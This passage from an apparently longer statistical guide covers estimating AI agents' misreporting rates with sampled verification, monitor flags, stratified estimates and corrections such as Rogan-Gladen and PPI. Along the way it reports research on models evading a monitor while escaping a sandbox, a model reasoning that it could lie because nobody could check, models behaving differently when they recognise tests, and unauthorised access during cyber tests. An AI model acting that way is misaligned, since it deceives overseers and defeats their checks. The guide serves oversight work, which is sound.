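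Gao classes a run as unresolved when what the agent should have done depended on a reply it never received. Of 30 completed test runs, 23 met every requirement, two violated a requirement, and five were unresolved. Checking only the end result would have given seven failures. Gao separately counted two more runs that broke off partway, because an interruption is a fault in the measurement and not a finding about the agent.

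The overseer can then calculate the rate twice, first counting all the unresolved reports as accurate and then counting them all as misreports. Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 reports and finds 40 misreports, 940 accurate reports and 20 that the evidence can't settle. The misreport rate in the sample is between 4% and 6%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't account for chance in the choice of sample, and checking more reports won't narrow it if the same share remains unresolved.

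Leaving out the unresolved reports would give 40 out of 980, or 4.1%, but this is right only if they resemble the rest, and often they don't. Sediqin and colleagues also looked for answers that agents had reached without doing the work. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, they found 25 such cases in 97 tasks but couldn't reach a verdict on 28, mostly because the agent had left no output to examine. The rate was 36% among tasks with a verdict, but across all 97 it could be anywhere from 26% to 55%.

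When misreports are rare, the uncertainty from unresolved reports can easily exceed the misreporting rate itself. If a tenth of the invented company's reports remained unresolved, about the share of tasks that Sediqin and colleagues could not re-grade, its bounds would be ten percentage points apart, while the true rate is only 4.2%. Better logging would then improve the estimate more than a larger sample would.

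### When the verifier is wrong

When misreports are rare, even a small error rate in verification can distort the estimate of how often they occur. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reports are false, or 1%. The verifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 accurate reports as false, which adds 99. The measured rate is 199 in 10,000, or 1.99%, almost double the true one. Missing some false reports lowers the measured rate, but by much less. If the verifier also missed a tenth of them, the measured rate would still be 1.89%.

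In the company's case, the same verifier would wrongly mark about 192 of the 19,160 accurate reports as false, raising the measured rate from 4.2% to about 5.2%. The relative error is largest for the most reliable agents, and comparisons between agents become even less accurate if the verifier's error rates differ between them.

Johnson and Kotz (1986), in *Estimation from Binomial Data with Classifiers of Known and Unknown Imperfections*, give a correction for cases where the verifier's error rates are known:

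true rate = (measured rate − false condemnation rate) ÷ (share of misreports caught − false condemnation rate)

With the figures above, this is 0.99% divided by 99%, which gives the true rate of 1%. But the result depends heavily on the error rate the overseer assumes. If the overseer assumed a false condemnation rate of 1.5% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.5%, half the true one. If the overseer assumed 2%, the corrected rate would be negative.

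It is usually safer to find and remove the verifier's errors. The first step is to re-check every report the verifier flagged as a misreport. In a sample of 1,000 reports with a true misreporting rate of 1%, the verifier flags about 20, of which about half are accurate, so re-checking them takes little work and removes most of the inflation in the estimate. But re-checking only flagged reports can only lower the count, so the overseer also needs to re-check a random sample of the cleared reports and scale up the result. If the overseer re-checks a tenth of them, each missed misreport found there represents about ten.

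When the two reviews disagree, someone has to decide between them, ideally without knowing which reviewer reached which verdict. Dong and colleagues used a similar design, in which two language models first labelled all 150 runs and disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure in 74. Two groups of people then independently reviewed those 74 runs, along with 30 randomly chosen runs on which the models had agreed, and a majority vote settled the remaining disputes. But the study included only runs recorded as failures, so it could not measure how often the benchmarks had passed runs that should have failed.

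### Two fallible checks and no perfect one

Sometimes no verification method is accurate enough to be treated as ground truth. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues note in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (2004) that an infallible classifier may not exist or may cost too much, and that the raw counts from a fallible one give no information about its error rates. For example, a verifier could mark 2% of reports as false either because it is perfect and 2% are false, or because all the reports are true and it wrongly marks 2% of them.

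A second fallible check can supply the missing information. When two checks each classify the same reports as true or false, there are four possible combinations of results, which give three independent proportions. Those are too few to estimate five unknowns: the misreport rate and the sensitivity and specificity of each check. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that the unknowns can be estimated using two groups of reports with different misreport rates, such as reports on two kinds of task. There are then six independent proportions and six unknowns, provided that each check has the same error rates in both groups.

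Two checks that are usually right can produce the same counts as two that are usually wrong. Swartz and colleagues remove this remaining ambiguity by adding a constraint. With only two categories, it is enough to assume that a check's two error rates add up to less than one, or equivalently that its Youden's J is above zero.

The harder assumption is that the two checks err independently. Among accurate reports, and likewise among misreports, a mistake by one check must not make a mistake by the other more likely. Johnson and Kotz rely on the same assumption when they use an imperfect standard to measure the errors of a new method. Suppose that 1% of reports are misreports, and that two reviewers each catch all of them but also wrongly flag 1% of the accurate reports. If their mistakes are independent, they will both flag only about one accurate report in 10,000, and their disagreements will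 reveal the errors. If ambiguous logs mislead both reviewers about the same reports, they will agree on every report, and the model will give an error rate of zero for both reviewers and a misreport rate of 1.99%.

Two people reading the same transcript, or two language models from the same family, are a poor pair of checks because they tend to make the same mistakes. A database check and a person reading the log are a better pair because they fail for different reasons. Even these two would share an error if the company had defined "done" wrongly for that kind of task.

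## How to choose which reports to verify

Even accurate verification gives a wrong misreporting rate if the overseer checks an unrepresentative set of reports. The overseer can guard against this by selecting reports at random and recording each report's probability of being selected. The selection steps have to follow a fixed order, because otherwise an agent's behaviour or a reviewer's preferences can influence which reports are selected.

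### Preparing the list and drawing from it

The overseer first defines the population, the complete list of reports that the rate will describe. For the invented company, this is all 20,000 reports filed in the month, including those from runs that crashed and restarted. A report missing from the list cannot be selected, and no later calculation can correct for its absence. Such gaps can matter a great deal, as they did for Advani's AppWorld rate, which left out runs that ended without a status.

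Even a careful search can miss incidents if it starts from an incomplete list of runs. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this set left out some runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed the missing runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

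The overseer then waits until each report is final before checking it. An agent that can still edit its report might correct it if it notices a check, which would make the verified reports more accurate than the rest. Evidence can be lost during the wait, because databases change and logs expire. The company should save the log and a snapshot of the final state for every task when the agent files its report, and decide later which ones to examine.

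Next, the overseer sorts the reports into *strata*, groups that it will sample separately. The company can sort by whether the agent claimed "done" or "not done" and by whether the monitor flagged the report, which gives four strata. A random sample of 500 reports drawn without strata would typically include only about 50 "not done" reports and two or three underclaims, and about one such sample in twelve would include no underclaims. Stratifying lets the company decide in advance how many "not done" reports to verify.

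The strata must be based on information that exists for every report before verification, and each report must fall into exactly one stratum. The monitor's settings must also stay the same throughout. If the company lowers the threshold for a flag halfway through the month, "flagged" means something different in each half, so the company should rerun the monitor on all the reports at one threshold or treat the two halves as separate strata.

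Within each stratum, a random-number generator selects the reports. A reviewer who picks "typical" reports will probably favour the ones that are easy to check. The same bias can return if the reviewer replaces a selected report that proves hard to verify with an easier one. The overseer should instead keep the difficult report in the sample and count it as unresolved.

Finally, the overseer records every report's chance of selection. If the company verifies 200 of its 2,000 "not done" reports at random, each had a 1 in 10 chance and stands for ten reports in the weighted estimate. If it verifies 300 of the 18,000 "done" reports, each stands for 60. The chances can differ between strata, but none can be zero. Statisticians call this design *double sampling*, or two-phase sampling, because it takes an easy measurement on a large sample and an accurate one on a random part of it.

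### Why verifying only flagged reports fails

The most common mistake is to verify only the reports that the monitor flagged. It is a tempting one, since flagged reports are where misreports are easiest to find. Consider 1,000 reports, of which 100 are misreports, and the monitor described earlier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

| | Misreports | Accurate reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
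| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |

An overseer who verifies all 170 flagged reports finds 80 misreports, so the monitor's precision is 47%. But the overseer can't tell from these checks how many misreports the monitor missed among the other 830 reports. Without that number, the overseer can't determine the overall misreport rate or the monitor's sensitivity.

Verifying some unflagged reports solves the problem only if the calculation accounts for how small a fraction of them was verified. Suppose the overseer verifies all 170 flagged reports and a random tenth of the unflagged ones, 83 in all, and finds two misreports among the 83. Pooling the 253 verified reports would make three estimates badly wrong, even though every check was correct. The estimated misreport rate would be 82 out of 253, or 32%, when the true rate is 10%. The monitor would appear to have caught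 80 of 82 misreports, a sensitivity of 98%, and to have left only 81 of 171 accurate reports unflagged, a specificity of 47%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when doctors order a definitive examination mostly for patients with a positive screening test. They call the resulting distortion *verification bias*, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Here, the correction counts each verified unflagged report ten times, which turns the two missed misreports into 20 and restores the true figures of 10%, 80% and 90%.

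The correction assumes that, among reports with the same flag, whether a report is verified doesn't depend on whether it is true. Random selection guarantees this. If the overseer verified the unflagged reports that had drawn customer complaints, those 83 would probably contain more misreports than 83 chosen at random, and multiplying by ten would overstate the total.

A monitor that flags nothing is the extreme case. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, along with the automatic gate meant to catch its failures. The gate flagged none of the 100 test conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. An overseer who verified only flagged conversations would have had nothing to verify and might have reported a defect rate of zero.

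The correction formula given earlier for a fallible check does not help either, because when the measured rate is zero it gives zero or a negative number, whatever error rates the overseer enters. Reading some of the unflagged conversations would have exposed the problem quickly. Two annotators independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts, and one found defects in 15 and the other in 9.

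The gate raised no flags mostly because it was badly designed. A language model also judged the conversations and noted suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220, but the gate didn't use those notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The study is poor evidence of how much monitors usually miss, because it covers a single ordering agent, uses generated conversations that over-represent difficult situations, and counts many defects that are not misreports. It still shows that an overseer who looks only at flags can't tell a broken monitor from a month without misreports.

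Monitors may also miss more as agents improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. In one experiment, its researchers had models try to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in the weakest environment, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model declined to try. Escaping is a different task from writing a false report, but the result is a good reason not to assume that unflagged reports are accurate.

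### Giving riskier reports a higher chance

Many monitors produce a score instead of a yes/no flag. The overseer can use the score to give suspicious reports a higher chance of selection without excluding the others. Pinterest samples content this way every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

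Each item's chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives every item a chance of being selected, including those that existing models score as harmless. If an item has no score yet, the system can give it the day's median score. To estimate the misreport rate per report, the company would leave views out of the weight. With a constant of 0.01, a report that scores 0.90 would then have a weight of 0.91 and one that scores 0.01 would have a weight of 0.02, so the first would be about 45 times as likely to be verified.

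To draw the sample in a single pass, the system generates a random number between 0 and 1 for each item, takes the negative of its logarithm and divides by the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results. A separate check then decides whether each sampled item breaks the rules, without using the risk score. Pinterest uses a language model for this check, and human reviewers monitor the model. The final calculation weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

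In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11.4 times as high with this method as with sampling by views alone, for the same number of checks. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score progressively less informative in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the confidence interval became 27% and then 63% wider. By contrast, an overseer who verifies only flagged reports counts fewer of the misreports when the monitor is worse.

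Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues varied the power to which they raised the score. Raising it from zero, which ignores the score, to one narrowed the interval by about 46%, and a power of two narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At a power of four, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at one. This happens because the sample rarely includes a violation with a low score, but when it does, that item represents a very large number of others and can move the whole estimate.

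The *effective sample size* gives some warning of this. To calculate it, the overseer adds up the number of reports that each verified report stands for, squares the total, and divides by the sum of the individual squares. Suppose 90 verified reports stand for five reports each and ten stand for 200 each. The total is 2,450, and the formula gives about 15, so by this measure the 100 checks give about as much information as 15 equally weighted ones.

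That figure can understate the estimate's precision, because it doesn't account for the extra misreports that the method finds. In Pinterest's simulation, the effective sample size at a power of two was 8% of the actual one, yet the interval was narrower than at a power of one. Dobi and colleagues therefore also track the number of violations found and recommend the smallest power that finds enough of them.

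Strata are the simpler choice for most companies because they are easy to explain and the overseer knows exactly how many reports of each kind it will check. The overseer can still use a monitor's scores by dividing reports into low, medium and high scores instead of just flagged and unflagged.

### Several checks from one session

The methods so far select one report at a time. But sometimes most of the work is in reopening an agent's session, restoring its files and understanding the task, and checking more actions from that session then takes little extra effort. In that case, an overseer may prefer to sample sessions and check ten actions in each.

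Actions in the same session tend to get similar verdicts. An agent that misunderstood the task or had a broken tool may misreport several actions for the same reason. Yang and colleagues saw similar clustering of unfaithful claims within the work reports they studied. The *within-session correlation* measures this similarity. It is zero when one action's verdict doesn't help predict the others in the session, and one when every action in a session gets the same verdict.

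The number of independent checks that would carry the same information is:

effective checks = total checks ÷ (1 + (checks per session − 1) × within-session correlation)

With ten actions per session and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. Six hundred checks then provide about as much information as 162 independent ones. At a misreport rate of 4.2%, the margin of error would be about 3.1 percentage points, whereas an overseer who ignored the clustering would calculate 1.6.

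| Actions checked per session | Sessions | Total checks | Effective checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 300 | 600 | 462 |
| 5 | 120 | 600 | 273 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 162 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 90 |

At this correlation, no session can contribute more than the equivalent of 3.3 independent checks, however many of its actions the overseer examines. Checking only one action per session can also be inefficient. Suppose that opening a session takes five times as much work as checking an action. The work needed to check ten actions in each of 60 sessions would also cover one action in each of 150 sessions, or three in each of about 112. These plans provide the equivalent of about 162, 150 and 210 independent checks, respectively, so checking three actions per session is the best of the three.

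Sampling by session causes the loss of precision. If the invented company instead draws individual reports at random from its 20,000, few of them will share a session, so it will lose almost no precision even though the reports are clustered.

Drawing by session also gives reports from long sessions a smaller chance of selection if the overseer checks the same number of reports in each session, as happened in Yang and colleagues' sample. The overseer can correct for this by recording each report's overall chance of selection, which is the session's chance of selection multiplied by the report's chance within the session.

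### Agents that recognise or predict checks

Random selection makes the verified reports representative only if agents can't tell in advance which reports the overseer will check. Suppose the company's agents could recognise half the tasks whose reports the overseer would check, and reported accurately on those. The misreport rate would then be about 2.1% in the sample but still about 4.2% across all other reports. A larger sample would make the overseer more confident in the estimate without correcting this error.

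Models sometimes reason about whether anyone can check them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes a test of an early version of its o3 model that had not yet had any safety training. The model had filled in a survey privately and then had to give a review board a copy of its answers. It reasoned, "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie", then considered whether a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions.

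Newer models very often suspect that they are being tested. According to 凤凰网, in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Such suspicion need not change what a model does. Anthropic's own measure is closer to behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, but gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

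The effect of recognising a test on a model's behaviour is hard to isolate. The safety organisation Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the model reasoned about how the test would be graded in 48% of samples, and recognised a test of its alignment, meaning its honesty or ethical conduct, in 14%. Among samples in which GPT-5 acted deceptively, it recognised an alignment test in only 7%. This looked like evidence that the model behaved better when it recognised a test, and the system card OpenAI published with the model described it that way.

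Apollo Research withdrew that interpretation after a closer analysis. Rates of test awareness and deception both varied between environments, which created a correlation when the researchers pooled all 3,110 samples. Within most environments, the two were not significantly related. In one, deception was more common when the model recognised the test, perhaps because it reasoned longer about the ethical conflict.

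Experiments that change the model's awareness of being tested give better evidence. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* summarises one in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models. Removing signs that the model had recognised a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

A smaller experiment suggests that models differ in how much they change their behaviour when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, but for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice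 calls it very tentative.

Awareness of being tested can also make agents look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct description of what the test measured improved its performance, and an incorrect one reduced it. An overseer therefore can't just assume that agents were on their best behaviour in a staged test and adjust the measured misreporting rate upward.

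More realistic tests reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated work at an AI company and found them close to chance at telling these runs from real use as a coding assistant. But those models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than Mythos 5.2, and a newer model may recognise a simulation that an older one can't.

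Random checks of live work are less exposed to this problem, because the task is real and reports are selected for checking only after the agent has filed them. While writing a report, the agent has no way to tell whether that report will be checked. An agent might still assume that any report could be checked and become more careful with all of them. This would lower the true misreport rate, and the sample would correctly reflect the lower rate.

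Agents may also think about oversight less often in ordinary work. In samples of live traffic, OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of conversations with its coding agent Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. However, people reviewed only the cases that an automatic search had flagged, so these figures, like any count of flagged reports, miss cases that weren't flagged. They also leave out reasoning that a model didn't write down, so the true rates could be considerably higher.

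Live checks can still become predictable. If the company verified only large payments, or turned on detailed logging only for tasks it planned to check, agents could notice the pattern or learn it through training. OpenAI warns that developers who turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests, and train against those tests, may favour models that misbehave only where nobody is checking. The company should therefore log all tasks the same way, keep the list of selected reports where agents can't read it, and give every kind of report some chance of selection, including kinds it has never found to be false.

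## How to calculate the rate from a verified subsample

After verifying a random part of each stratum, the overseer has to combine the results into one rate. The standard method is double sampling, which the statistician Aaron Tenenbein proposed in 1970. Evans, Guttman and colleagues summarise his reasoning in *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*. Combining many cheap classifications with a few accurate ones can give a more precise estimate than spending the same budget only on accurate ones.

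Official statisticians face the same problem. According to *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013), a US survey and the agricultural census gave different numbers of farms in 2007, and sampling error alone could not explain the gap. Until then, the agency responsible had assumed that its surveys were free of misclassification.

### The stratified estimate

Consider the company's 18,000 "done" reports, where every misreport is an overclaim. The monitor flagged 1,000 of them. The company verified 200 of the flagged reports and 400 of the others, choosing at random within each group, with these results:

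| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 17,000 |
| Share of all "done" reports | 5.56% | 94.44% |
| Verified | 200 | 400 |
| Found false | 80 | 8 |
| Misreport rate among those verified | 40% | 2% |
| Estimated overclaims in the stratum | 400 | 340 |

The stratified estimate multiplies each stratum's verified rate by the stratum's share of all reports and adds the results:

estimated rate = (share flagged × rate among verified flagged reports) + (share unflagged × rate among verified unflagged reports)

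This gives 5.56% × 40% + 94.44% × 2%, or 4.1%, which corresponds to 400 + 340 = 740 overclaims. The estimate matches the true number only because the example uses convenient figures. Another random sample of the same size would give a slightly different estimate, and the *standard error* measures how far such estimates typically are from the true value.

To find the standard error, start with one stratum. If a proportion *r* of *n* randomly chosen reports is false, the variance of that proportion is r(1 − r)/n. Multiplying a quantity by a share multiplies its variance by the square of the share. The company drew the two samples independently, so the variances add:

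variance = (share flagged)² × r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + (share unflagged)² × r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the verified misreport rates in the flagged and unflagged strata, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of reports verified. The flagged stratum contributes 0.0556² × 0.4 × 0.6/200, or 0.0000037, to the variance. The unflagged stratum contributes 0.9444² × 0.02 × 0.98/400, or 0.0000437. The standard error is the square root of the total, 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 2.8% to 5.5%, or about 500 to 980 overclaims.

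These formulas treat each stratum as much larger than its sample. But the company has verified a fifth of its flagged reports, and the reports it has already checked carry no uncertainty. Multiplying each stratum's variance by the fraction of its reports left unverified corrects for this, but lowers the standard error only to 0.68 points.

The unflagged stratum accounts for 92% of the variance, even though it received two thirds of the checks and has a much lower misreport rate. Each verified report in it represents 42.5 reports, so finding nine false reports there instead of eight would raise the estimate by 0.24 percentage points. One more false report among the verified flagged reports would raise it by only 0.03 percentage points.

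### Three simpler calculations that go wrong

An overseer who skips the weighting could arrive at any of three other figures from the same data:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| False reports among all those verified (88 of 600) | 14.7% |
| Flagged reports among all "done" reports (1,000 of 18,000) | 5.6% |
| Estimated overclaims among flagged reports only (400 of 18,000) | 2.2% |
| Stratified estimate (740 of 18,000) | 4.1% |

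Pooling the verified reports, the mistake described earlier, gives a misreporting rate of 14.7% because flagged reports make up a third of the verified subsample but only 5.6% of the month's "done" reports.

Counting only confirmed flags gives a rate of 2.2%, which leaves out the 340 overclaims the monitor missed. The company can still report this figure as a lower bound, subject to sampling error.

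Counting flags gives 5.6%, fairly close to 4.1%, but the count includes about 600 accurate reports and omits about 340 false ones, and these errors partly cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true misreport rate at which such errors cancel completely. It equals the monitor's false-alarm rate divided by the sum of its false-alarm and miss rates, which is 7.0% for the company's monitor. Counting flags overstates the misreport rate when the true rate is below 7.0% and understates it when the true rate is above.

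The flag count therefore also understates changes in the number of overclaims. If overclaims doubled from 740 to 1,480 while the monitor's error rates stayed the same, flags would rise by only about 37%, from 1,000 to about 1,370.

### Why the stratified estimate is Tenenbein's

Tenenbein used a simple random subsample, drawn from all the reports without regard to their flags. He derived the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the value of the rate that makes the observed data most probable. When the monitor and the verification both have yes-or-no results, his estimate equals the stratified one.

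The three unknowns are the share of reports that the monitor flags, the misreport rate among flagged reports and the misreport rate among unflagged reports. The probability of the data is a product of three factors, each containing only one unknown. The first factor covers how many reports are flagged, the second how many verified flagged reports are false, and the third how many verified unflagged reports are false. Each factor is largest when its unknown equals the observed proportion. Combining the three proportions into an overall rate gives the stratified formula.

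The company fixed in advance how many flagged and unflagged reports it would check, whereas in Tenenbein's design these numbers vary by chance. This affects the standard error but not the formula for the estimate.

With a simple random subsample, the variance has a form that shows how much the monitor contributes:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n] × [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

Here r is the overall misreport rate, n is the number of reports verified, N is the total number of reports, and ρ is the correlation between whether a report is flagged and whether it is false. The first bracket is the variance from the verified reports alone. The second shows the reduction from using the monitor, which is zero if the flags are unrelated to whether reports are false.

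For the company, ρ² is about 0.19. With 600 simple random checks, using the monitor's flags would reduce the standard error from 0.81 to 0.73 points, making the estimate as precise as one from about 740 checks without the flags. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that an automatic judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, where it increases the value of the human labels by about half. Below 0.2, Arawjo considers the judge too poor to use, and the company's monitor is just below that limit.

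The rule seems too strict for this case. The company already has a flag for every report, so using the flags in the calculation requires no new data, and it can also use them to verify flagged reports at a higher rate. Its actual plan of 200 and 400 checks has a standard error of 0.69 points. A simple random sample without a monitor would need about 830 checks to match that. This is still a modest gain from a monitor that finds over half the overclaims, because when misreports are rare, even a fairly low false-alarm rate leaves the correlation between flags and misreports weak.

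### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Another way to estimate the rate is to start with the monitor's flags and correct for its errors. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It has become popular for language models that grade other models' answers, a use Lee and colleagues describe.

Flags come from two sources. The monitor flags a share of the misreports equal to its sensitivity, and it flags a share of the accurate reports equal to one minus its specificity. So:

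flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. The algebra is the same as in the earlier correction for a fallible verifier, but here the monitor is fallible, and we estimate its error rates from the verified reports.

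The company must calculate those error rates with weights. Of an estimated 740 overclaims, 400 were flagged, so sensitivity is 54%. Of an estimated 17,260 accurate reports, 16,660 were not flagged, so specificity is 96.5%. Youden's J is 0.506. The corrected rate is (0.0556 + 0.9652 − 1)/0.506, or 4.1%.

The formula agrees with the stratified estimate because the weighted sensitivity and specificity were calculated using that estimate of 740 overclaims, so the agreement doesn't confirm either figure.

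Suppose the company forgets the weights and uses the 600 verified reports as they are. The monitor flagged 80 of the 88 false reports and left 392 of the 512 accurate ones unflagged, which suggests a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 77%. The correction then gives a rate of −27%. If the monitor flagged 23% of accurate reports, it would have flagged several thousand of the 18,000, but it flagged only 1,000. A rate this far below zero is a sign that the correction was misused, because the monitor that produced these flags can't have those error rates.

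Some researchers set negative results to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate, from an automatic judge's verdicts, how often different reviewers of a paper made similar points. The judge's estimated specificity was 91 out of 94, or 96.8%, so whenever it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the corrected rate became zero. This is reasonable for slightly negative results, which can easily arise by chance when the true rate is near zero. But with only 94 cases, the standard 95% interval for the specificity runs from about 91% to 99%, so the real threshold could be anywhere from 1% to 9%. An overseer should record the negative value before replacing it with zero, since a large one indicates a mistake that would otherwise be missed.

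### When old error rates are all there is

The Rogan-Gladen correction has one advantage over the stratified estimate when an overseer has to rely on an earlier month's verification. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) compares the two methods, calling the stratified estimate the calibration estimator. When the verified subsample is drawn at random from the population of interest, the stratified estimate always has the lower mean squared error, a measure that combines bias and variance. But statistical agencies often verify a sample once and apply the results for months, during which the true rate can change.

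Suppose the company stops verifying, and overclaims double to 1,480 the next month. The monitor keeps the same sensitivity and specificity and flags about 1,370 reports. If the company applies the first month's rates of 40% and 2% to the new flagged and unflagged totals, it estimates an overclaim rate of 4.9%, but the true rate is 8.2%. Verifying more reports in the first month would not have helped, because the 40% and 2% describe how likely a report was to be false when overclaims were half as common. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 8.2% because it uses the monitor's error rates on false and accurate reports, which haven't changed.

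That advantage depends on the monitor's error rates staying the same. Suppose the number of overclaims stays at 740, but a new model words them more convincingly and the monitor's sensitivity falls from 54% to 40%. The monitor then flags about 900 reports, and correcting with the old sensitivity gives a rate of 3.0% instead of 4.1%. The company would think honesty had improved when the monitor had only become worse at detecting overclaims. Applying error rates measured on one agent to another carries the same risk. Verifying a new random sample each month avoids both problems, and old error rates are best used only for a provisional figure until the checks are complete.

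The correction also becomes unstable when the monitor is weak, because it divides by J. Halving J doubles the effect of any error in the flag rate or the specificity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which Mistral Large graded another model's answers to biology questions. The judge's J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. That interval includes zero, so the true J could be zero, which would make the correction undefined. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its interval before relying on any corrected figure.

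### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, is a newer method that also starts with the flag rate but doesn't estimate the monitor's sensitivity or specificity. It measures the monitor's average error on the verified reports and subtracts it. In its basic form, with a simple random subsample:

PPI estimate = flag rate among unverified reports + (misreport rate in subsample − flag rate in subsample)

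The term in brackets is the correction. If the monitor's flag rate in the subsample is higher than the rate of false reports there, the method lowers the flag rate for the unverified reports by the difference. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, as does *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024). The estimate is unbiased even if the monitor is poor, because on average the subsample has the same flag rate as the unverified reports. But a poor monitor can make the estimate very imprecise.

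Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this by adding a number, λ (lambda), that controls how much the estimate relies on the monitor:

PPI++ estimate = misreport rate in subsample + λ × (flag rate among unverified reports − flag rate in subsample)

Setting λ to one gives PPI, and setting it to zero ignores the monitor and uses only the verified reports. The method uses the data to calculate the λ that minimises the variance. For yes-or-no flags, this λ is the share of reports left unverified times the difference between the misreport rates of flagged and unflagged reports. For the company, it is 0.967 × (40% − 2%), or about 0.37.

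An example shows why λ matters. Suppose the company had drawn 600 of its 18,000 "done" reports at random, ignoring the flags, and 40 of them happened to be flagged. The expected number is about 33, and an excess of this size is ordinary chance. Suppose also that 16 of the 40 flagged reports were false, as were 11 of the 560 unflagged ones. The misreport rate in the subsample is 27 of 600, or 4.5%. This is probably too high, because flagged reports make up 6.7% of the subsample but only 5.5% of the 17,400 unverified reports.

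PPI subtracts the entire difference of 1.15 points and gives 3.4%. That is too much, because replacing an unflagged report with a flagged one raises the expected number of misreports by 0.38 rather than 1. PPI++ subtracts 0.37 × 1.15, or 0.42 points, and gives 4.1%. The stratified formula applied to these 600 checks gives exactly the same answer, since both methods correct for the same surplus of flagged reports.

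Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. When a very accurate image classifier identified spiral galaxies, PPI and PPI++ gave nearly the same intervals, both much narrower than intervals from the verified images alone. In a smaller set of 1,596 observations of deforestation, PPI did worse than ignoring the predictions once the verified part was large, while PPI++ did better than both.

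Both formulas assume that every report had the same chance of verification. The company's actual sample of 200 flagged and 400 unflagged reports violates this, and entering its unweighted figures into the PPI formula gives −14%. An overseer with a stratified sample can use either a weighted version of the method or the stratified estimate.

### Which method is most precise

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods mathematically. It proves that PPI never has a larger variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that their variances are equal only if the monitor is perfect. Both results assume that the reports are independent draws from one population, that the reports to verify are chosen at random, independently of the flags and the truth, and that both the verified and unverified groups are large.

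For yes-or-no flags, rearranging the Rogan-Gladen formula shows why. Take the sensitivity and specificity from the simple random subsample. If the overseer applies the correction to the subsample's own flag rate, it returns the subsample's misreport rate exactly, because the error rates came from those same reports. If the overseer applies it to the flag rate among the unverified reports instead, the result changes by the difference between the two flag rates divided by J. So the Rogan-Gladen estimate is:

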